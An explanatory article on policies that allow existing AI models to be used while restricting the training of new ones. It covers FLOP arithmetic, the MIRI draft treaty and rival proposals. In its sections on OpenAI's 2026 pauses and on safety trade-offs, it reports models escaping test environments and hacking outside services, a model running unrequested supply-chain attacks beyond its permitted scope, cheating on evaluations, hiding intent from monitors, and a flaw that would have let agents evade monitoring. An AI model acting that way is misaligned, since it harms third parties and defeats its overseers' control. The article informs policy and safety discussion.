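# Allowing the use of existing AI models while restricting the training of new ones

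## What does it mean to allow the use of existing AI models but restrict the making of new ones?

A use-only policy lets people run existing AI models but restricts the training of new ones. The restriction is normally a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer may not train a model, or may do so only with permission. Under such a policy, a law firm could keep using its current chatbot and a hospital could keep running software built on a current model, but the company that supplies them could not train a larger successor. Supporters fear what more capable systems might do, and they think people can prevent those systems without giving up the present ones.

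The policy requires a distinction between using a model and making one. How clear that distinction is depends on what a model consists of and how developers produce it.

### How developers make a model, and what happens when someone runs it

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training sets these weights automatically. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next stretch of text. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

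Developers train AI models in stages. The first, pre-training, gives a model its general abilities by training it on an enormous collection of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

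Developers then refine the model through post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model meant for clinical use. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Post-training usually needs much less computation than pre-training, but it also changes the weights.

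Inference is the running of a finished model. A user types a question, the computer passes it through the network, and an answer comes out one piece at a time. The weights don't change. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from one day to the next, it is ordinarily because the surrounding software has stored text and inserted it into the new conversation. That software is part of the scaffold, the tools, memory and repeated attempts that developers build around a model to get more out of it. A company may also save its users' conversations and train on them later, which is a separate step from inference.

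A model's weights, or parameters, are a natural place to draw the line between using it and making a new one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws the line there. It defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and excludes prompting because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

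### Open-weight and closed models

Running a model requires a copy of the file that holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells or gives access through a service. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy.

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access to AI models between full secrecy and full openness. Within that range, some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through the service, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5. This complicates the idea of "use", because the customer's data changes a version of the weights even though the customer never sees them. Legislators who wanted to permit "use of closed models" would have to decide whether to include this kind of fine-tuning.

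Open-weight and open-source mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who downloads such a model can run it, copy it and fine-tune it, but cannot reproduce it from scratch. This helps a use-only policy, because publishing the weights lets people use a model without giving them everything they would need to make it. But publication also makes the model harder to restrict later, because nobody can recall a published file, whereas a government that wants to limit a closed model can contact the one company that controls it.

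"Existing models" include many more than the few famous ones. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in mid-2025. Among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others.

### Why the two activities look separable

The size of a computation is easiest to express in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Two rules of thumb cover most language models. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words into which software cuts text. Then:

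- training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- running costs about 2 × N FLOP for each token.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about 6. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives both figures as the standard approximation and credits them to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) still relies on them. The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. According to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how performance grows with scale, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, or about 4 operations, which brings the total to 6.

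Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a realistic size, as Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Running the same model takes 2 × (70 × 10⁹), or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the training run uses as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens. By these rules, a model of any size must process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before its use has taken as much compute as its training.

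The table converts these figures into time on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip commonly used for comparison, at its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

| Task for the 70-billion-weight model | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 202 years |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 71 minutes |
| Generating one answer of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.14 seconds |
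| Generating 45 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 202 years |

In practice, chips run below their rated speed, often far below it when they generate text for one user. Pre-training the model still takes far more chips than running it. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so two chips can hold it and answer questions. To pre-train it in three months at half the rated speed, a developer would need about 1,600 chips working together. A regulator who looked for large clusters of connected chips would have a fair chance of finding developers who were pre-training new models, and could leave the use of existing models alone.

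Even intensive use of a model on a single problem takes far less compute than training it. If a user has the model attempt a problem 100 times and write 10,000 tokens each time, the attempts together take a thousand times as much compute as the single answer in the table. The training run still takes 45 million times as much as all 100 attempts.

Inference takes little computation only when it is counted per user. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If that many people each asked our model for one 1,000-token answer a day, their combined use would overtake the training run's computation in about nine weeks. Developers know this, so *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* counts both training and lifetime use in a model's total cost. Training differs from inference more in how the computation is organized than in its total amount. A pre-training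 run is one connected computation that produces one new file, while inference consists of billions of small jobs that can be independent of each other. A law that capped total computation per model would therefore restrict the use of popular existing models.

The other is fine-tuning, in the second row of the table. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 million, which is a small amount for a busy service. Yet 10 million tokens can be enough for effective fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones, which comes to 10 million tokens at 10,000 tokens an example. The amount of compute therefore distinguishes pre-training from inference very well, but it does not distinguish training in general from inference.

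The approximations also omit a term that grows with the length of the text, which *ScAn-Bench* includes in its fuller formula, and they don't count the failed runs and trial experiments that precede a successful one. These omissions are far too small to close the gap of ten orders of magnitude between a single answer and a training run.

### Four possible policies

A government can restrict use, making, both or neither, and each choice has a real or proposed example.

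Özcan and colleagues found that in mid-2025 the United States had no enforceable framework specifically governing the development or deployment of open-weight models. The European Union also permits both training and use, but it attaches duties to general-purpose models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* defines partly by training above 10²³ FLOP.

A government can also restrict use while leaving training alone, as the US did in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. To comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the controls had ended.

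The use-only policy is the reverse, and the examples of it are proposals. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and preserve access to current applications. It would also restrict both the making and the use of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its first article forbids the parties to develop or deploy such systems. One law can therefore combine two of the four policies by applying each to a different class of system.

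### What a use-only policy needs in order to work

Five conditions have to hold, and each of them is open to doubt.

1. Can a law tell the two acts apart? A test based on the weights is clear, but it makes a trainer of every small firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents. A test based on the amount of computation spares the small firm, and then somebody has to decide how many small changes add up to a new model. There is not even agreement on what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a dispute over whether thresholds should cover pre-training alone or also the computation that goes into post-training and inference.

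2. Is the permitted stock safe enough to run? The policy tolerates whatever existed on the cutoff date, so a later date admits more capable models. Scher and colleagues concede the point for their own plan. If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could substantially automate AI research, they hold that governments would have to control inference as well as training. Safety on the cutoff date is also not quite enough, because better scaffolds can raise what an old model does without touching its weights.

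3. Does the stock stop growing? The stock here means distinct models, so a million copies of one file count once. New entries could come from several directions: a model that its developer had finished but not released by the cutoff date, a model from a country outside the agreement, or one that somebody trained legally below the threshold with methods better than those of the year before. A closed model whose weights leak adds nothing to the stock, strictly speaking, but it does add to what the public can run.

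4. Does use lead to new models? The outputs of a model can serve as training data for another, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the first model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Researchers can also have existing models write their code and run their experiments. If permitted use speeds up the forbidden activity, or makes it cheap enough to slip under the threshold, then allowing the one undermines the ban on the other.

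5. Can anyone check compliance? This is a different matter from the first condition. A statute might define training perfectly while the inspector at the data centre sees only racks of chips drawing power, and the same chips can do both jobs. Scher and colleagues think verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. An inspector would still have to establish what those chips were computing, preferably without reading the private conversations and trade secrets that pass through them.

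## Who has proposed this, and what would each proposal allow?

Most of the well-known calls to stop or slow AI development would leave existing models in use, though few spell out what people could then do with them. An early example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories kept training. The signatories didn't ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. They hoped for an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adjusted. The letter set no limit on computation, so a developer could not be sure before a training run whether the result would count as more powerful than GPT-4.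 It also didn't cover models whose weights were public.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most explicit proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they want governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body under their joint control would administer four rules on training:

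- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and open its training code and data to the technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Post-training has a lower ceiling of its own, 10²³ FLOP.

The ceiling on post-training matters most for existing models, because Scher and colleagues count any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. A developer therefore could not continue pre-training an old model up to the 10²⁴ limit.

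Under the limit of 10²³ FLOP, the owner of the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section could train it on about 240 billion more tokens, or 1.6% of the original 15 trillion. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take less than a two-thousandth of the computation at the reporting threshold. A firm could therefore adapt an old model to its own documents without asking anyone, but the ban would stop a developer from rebuilding the model on a large new dataset.

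These rules do not cover running a model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using models created before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The word "created" implies that a model finished but not yet released by the cutoff date would still count as existing, which settles one of the doubtful cases about that date. This exemption also gives developers a reason to finish their largest models before the agreement takes effect.

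Scher and colleagues say developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and the team concedes that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". It thinks governments can still prevent large modifications, which need many chips for a long time. Governments would therefore allow the use of old closed models because it is valuable, although they could stop it, and the use of old open-weight models because published weights cannot be recalled.

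The limits would also make the old models the largest that anyone could legally use. A new model would have to be trained with less computation than DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already possess. But that treaty required navies to scrap dozens of ships, whereas the MIRI draft would leave every existing model running.

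The team set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares this to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the right response is to brake. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, which many organisations could afford. The team admits that allowing such runs is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, spent with the methods known when the agreement begins, won't be enough to produce a superintelligence.

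### Conditions on the use of old models

People could use old models freely only on a small scale. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to arrange this. Owners would still own their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

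Scher and colleagues chose 16 to match the training limits. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The threshold also determines which users of open-weight models need a declared facility. The 70-billion-weight model fits on two H100s, so a firm could run it in its own office without inspection. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs 25 H100s, so it would have to run in a declared facility. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the number of chips needed and bring it below the threshold.

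If the technical body could not tell whether chips in a declared facility were doing forbidden training, the operator would have to switch them off, even if they had only been answering customers' questions. States outside the agreement would have even less access. Members would need special approval to sell them AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop them from using AI models through online services. Continued access to the best existing models would then be one of the benefits of joining.

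The draft leaves inference otherwise unrestricted for two reasons. Inspectors can more easily establish that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. And as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for such work to make much difference. The second reason may no longer hold when the draft takes effect, because it would allow every model created before then, including models much more capable than those its designers had in mind.

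### Exceptions and restricted research

The head of the technical body could exempt activities that he or she considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. Scher and colleagues mention safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. Some exempted training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and others, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, could be approved by default. A company that made software for reading X-rays might therefore train a larger version, while the maker of a general chatbot could not. The draft leaves harder cases, such as a general model with extra medical training, to the technical body.

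Limits on computation would not hold for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would after two years produce what takes nine times as much today. They would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI;
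- methods of training across scattered sites, or of evading the limits;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this research into work it monitors and work states must ban. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

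These restrictions affect users as well as developers. Prompting would stay legal, but Scher and colleagues would also restrict advances in inference algorithms, because these can make AI more capable. Someone running an old model could therefore break the law by developing a general technique that made it much more capable. It is unclear whether an ambitious new scaffold would count as such a technique.

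To enforce the research rules, states would interview AI researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that governments could abuse the powers involved. But they argue that an unrestricted race could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. Only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon will find this persuasive, since others would see the harm from surveillance as certain and the benefit as speculative.

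The terms could also change after a state had signed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. Keeping the change in place for longer would require approval from both the United States and China. A company whose business was adapting old models could therefore face a lower limit on post-training at short notice.

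MIRI has not changed its three thresholds since 2025 and repeats them in its *Summary*, published in May 2026. The *Summary* omits the permission to use old models and the concession about open weights, but MIRI describes it as very abbreviated, and nothing in it suggests a change of mind. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still promised in the abstract to preserve access to current, safe applications.

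*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has the same limits on training as the November draft but would place them under a council of 15 states. A developer could go ahead with a run if the agency had not replied to its report or asked for more time within 30 days. Under the November draft, a run cannot begin until inspectors from both powers have agreed to it.

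### How the other proposals compare

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, calls for an international treaty under which developers could train more powerful general models only if they could guarantee that the models were safe. The restriction would apply to models that exceed any one of three thresholds: 10²⁵ FLOP of training, a trillion weights, or an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Nearly all existing AI would remain legal. The test score is meant to catch models that become powerful through better methods rather than more computation, but someone would have to predict the score before the training run.

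In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the London campaign organisation ControlAI proposes to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Its plan relies more than MIRI's on banning particular abilities, such as improving other AI or breaking out of the environment in which developers run the model. It would also require licences for large training runs and computing facilities, and a further licence to extend a licensed model's abilities substantially for a new application. Unlike a limit on future training, a ban on an ability can apply to existing models, so the plan protects those models less than MIRI's does and gives governments more ways to act if one proves dangerous.

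Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a third approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would also cap the speed at which a model may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. The speed cap restricts use directly, so it would apply even to existing models if somebody ran them on a large enough scale. Developers could still make models larger than most of those in use today before they reached the training cap.

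The Future of Life Institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which is one sentence long apart from its preamble. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. They give no threshold and do not mention existing models or open weights. People could sign it even if they agreed on nothing in the MIRI draft except its aim.

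| Proposal | What it would forbid | Where the limit lies | What people could do with existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | No figure | Continue to use them, by implication |
| PauseAI | Training more powerful general models without a guarantee of safety | 10²⁵ FLOP, a trillion weights or an expected 86% on MMLU | Continue to use nearly all of them |
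| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Superintelligence and certain dangerous abilities | Abilities, with licences for large training runs | Use them within the bans, with a new licence for major extensions |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | Training or running AI above the caps | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | Use them up to the cap on speed |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Developing superintelligence | No figure | Not mentioned |
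| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | Large training runs and some AI research | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training | Use them, and post-train them up to 10²³ FLOP |

All three proposals could fairly claim to let people keep the AI they have, but they leave different amounts of room for new models. Suppose a company wanted to train the 70-billion-weight model from scratch after each policy took effect, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's proposal would forbid the run. Aguirre's would allow it, since his cap is more than a hundred times what the run needs. The run would meet PauseAI's limits on computation and size, so approval would depend on the model's predicted test score. According to MIRI, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. MIRI's and PauseAI's limits would both keep new general models below that level, though PauseAI would allow a larger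 one if its developer could guarantee it was safe. Aguirre's cap is a hundred times PauseAI's.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans, but OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026. Its experience gives some idea of how separable training and use are in practice.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI said in a statement on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on products for customers also continued.

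This was a use-only policy for customers, but OpenAI also restricted its own use of its models. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then allowed this work to resume case by case. It also began to monitor all inference involving tools for Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

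The other pause lasted 11 days and began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models". The September pause therefore covered internal use of the models as well as training.

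Before OpenAI resumed, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access. A complete ban on inference would have ruled out these tests, because OpenAI had to run capable models to find out whether its defences could contain them.

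Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict training because of what the finished model might be able to do. OpenAI stopped because it was worried about what its models might do during research. Reinforcement learning involves running the model a great deal, because it has to attempt tasks before a program can score the attempts. A model with tools can cause harm during those attempts whether or not anyone updates its weights afterwards. OpenAI therefore based its restrictions on how risky the setting was, which ruled out some inference.

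If the MIRI draft treaty had taken effect in the autumn of 2026, Astra would have counted as an existing model, and using it would have been legal. But Scher and colleagues themselves hold that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control inference too. Astra may or may not be such a model, but its developer already considered ordinary permission insufficient for running it with tools.

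The pauses are weaker evidence on whether a treaty would work. They were short and voluntary, and OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told both organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs.

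## What are the practical arguments for and against treating use and training differently?

The main argument for treating use more leniently than training is that it is less disruptive and easier to enforce. People keep the benefits they already have, and governments police a handful of developers instead of hundreds of millions of users. The risk from use also looks smaller, because testers can examine an existing model but can only guess at what one that hasn't been trained yet would do. These arguments hold only if existing models are safe enough to run, and by the end of 2026 that is in doubt.

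### Benefits and reliance

A ban on use would meet far more resistance than a ban on training, which would only prevent future products, because it would take away tools that people rely on every week and that firms have built into their own products.

A ban on use could stop defenders from using AI to find and repair software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws that month than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of the rise probably reflects spending, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In curl, a heavily audited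 program, the model found only one minor flaw.

A ban on use would have stopped the defenders from doing this work, while attackers could have kept using any open-weight model they had already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

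The more hospitals and banks depend on a model, the harder it also becomes for a government to withdraw it if testers later find it dangerous. A law that permits existing models would be better if it stated in advance the conditions under which the government would withdraw one.

### How much testers know about existing models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that any dangerous properties a model develops will probably arise during training, when developers will also find them hardest to detect. Testers can probe a finished model for months, and its users will find faults that the testers missed. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos make a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI reports that they noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no disaster. Epoch adds that some of those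 comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

But testers often underestimate what a model can do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, one OpenAI model then succeeded on its first try, and AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Models also do better with more computation, and AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model's good safety record therefore covers only the conditions in which people have tried it.

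The argument from known dangers is stronger for older models. A model that the public has used for a year has a track record, but a use-only policy would also allow a model that its developer finished the day before the cutoff, which has almost none. A government could permit only models that the public has used for at least a year, but it would then have to withdraw the newest closed models and lose some of the benefits that the policy is supposed to protect.

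### Few makers and many users

A regulator can find the factories and data centres that training depends on, whereas policing what every user asks a chatbot would mean reading a vast number of private conversations. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. He also points out that one H100 chip draws about as much power as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town.

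This advantage shrinks as the training threshold falls. Many organisations could afford a training run at MIRI's limit, so a regulator would have to monitor far more than the ten or so at the frontier. Aguirre's higher cap would be much cheaper to enforce, but it would also let developers build much more capable models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training computation is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gave better answers the longer it ran on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computation. This would keep the number of regulated companies small and let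 inspectors look at how a developer runs its models internally as well as how it trains them.

### Would a freeze protect the firms and countries that are ahead?

Allowing use while restricting training would favor existing AI companies, at least at first. The MIRI draft would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling their largest models while limiting every new competitor to 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Competitors could build on open-weight models, but they could not train models as capable as the incumbents' largest ones.

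Countries would face the same problem. Scher compares the plan to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the nuclear powers keep their weapons and offered everyone else civilian nuclear energy in return. MIRI would similarly offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country without a strong AI industry might well doubt the bargain, since it would depend on foreign companies that can raise their prices or cut it off. China would have less reason to object. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that China's best AI company was about six months behind the United States, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, presumably because the United States could no longer extend it.

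Critics can also point to who is asking for regulation. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and 11 days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal rules on advanced AI, though not a freeze. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory audits and a regulator with the power to block a release. A large company can bear the costs of such rules more easily than a small one.

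Still, a freeze would hurt the leaders too, because investors value them for the models they have yet to build. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling the company's delays costly. A government worried about incumbents could also regulate their prices or require them to serve competitors, as it does with other legal monopolies.

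### Would a freeze prevent safer models?

People who want a freeze usually assume that the next model will be more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, suggest that a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company compares it with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, and Sol refused 59%.
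- In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

A freeze in August would have left customers with Sol.

AISI's results suggest that a newer model can be less safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI tested whether models would sneak malicious code into software that other people build on. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets were outside the permitted scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this behaviour, and Astra may have detected that the environment was a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it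 is less likely to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. On this evidence, newer models can be safer in some respects and less safe in others, so a freeze on training would prevent some improvements as well as some dangers.

A freeze on large training runs would still allow some repairs to existing models. Developers can add filters and monitoring without changing the weights, and the MIRI draft permits up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training, enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 billion more tokens. However, OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in pre-training, and the MIRI limits would rule out such changes to a large model. Repairs would also reach only closed models reliably, since people who have downloaded a flawed open-weight model can keep running the old copy.

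### What happens to the chips

A use-only policy leaves the chip industry with plenty of customers, because companies still need chips to run existing models. If chips accumulate while training is frozen, developers could start much larger training runs on the day the freeze ends, a situation AI researchers call a compute overhang.

If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then developers' effective training capacity grows sixfold each year. When a three-year freeze ended, developers would suddenly have 216 times (6³) as much capacity as when it began. If the ban on research had completely stopped methods from improving, only the added chips would count, and they would have eight times (2³) as much.

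A sudden jump in capability when the freeze ends would be dangerous because society would have no time to learn from the models in between, even though AI would be no more capable than it would have been without a freeze. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps, or by restricting chip production during the freeze. The MIRI draft would monitor the chips but not destroy them.

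Allowing the use of existing models also means keeping chips that could be used to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with large data centres could abandon it and train a dangerous model before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the factories would reduce this risk, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they trust inspections and political will to deter states from abandoning the agreement. They don't estimate how much this choice weakens security.

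Amodei's delay is a small example of catching up. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and that Amodei expected this to make up for some of the lost time, but far from all.

### The opposite view: regulate uses and leave training free

Others want the reverse policy, in which the law punishes harmful uses of AI but leaves developers free to train whatever they like. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, compares a model to a hammer because the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make one. The firm adds that rules on development burden small companies without protecting consumers directly, since fraud is illegal whatever tool the criminal uses.

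Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so if the law makes developers liable for misuse, only large companies with good lawyers will build models (quoted in Willison, 2024). He would instead regulate AI in high-risk settings such as healthcare and criminal justice. Fast.ai's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if the law demands that a model be impossible to misuse, its developer has to keep everyone else away from the weights and offer only a narrow service. The essay warns that only a few organisations would then have full access to a powerful technology.

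In the United States, training restrictions also face a free-speech argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If weights are also speech, the government would need a very good reason to require permission to produce or publish them.

The argument that code is protected speech probably does not extend to training a model. Programmers can read the ideas in source code, but nobody can do that with a list of a trillion weights, and a large training run is more like operating a factory than writing. The court in *Junger* also accepted that the government may consider what code does when regulating it. MIRI's restrictions on research would be much harder to defend than its limits on training, because they extend to teaching and publishing. Scher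 and colleagues note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating uses can be at least as burdensome as regulating models, and they give the EU's AI Act as an example. Every hospital or employer that adopts AI has to comply, so some won't adopt it, and developers lose customers.

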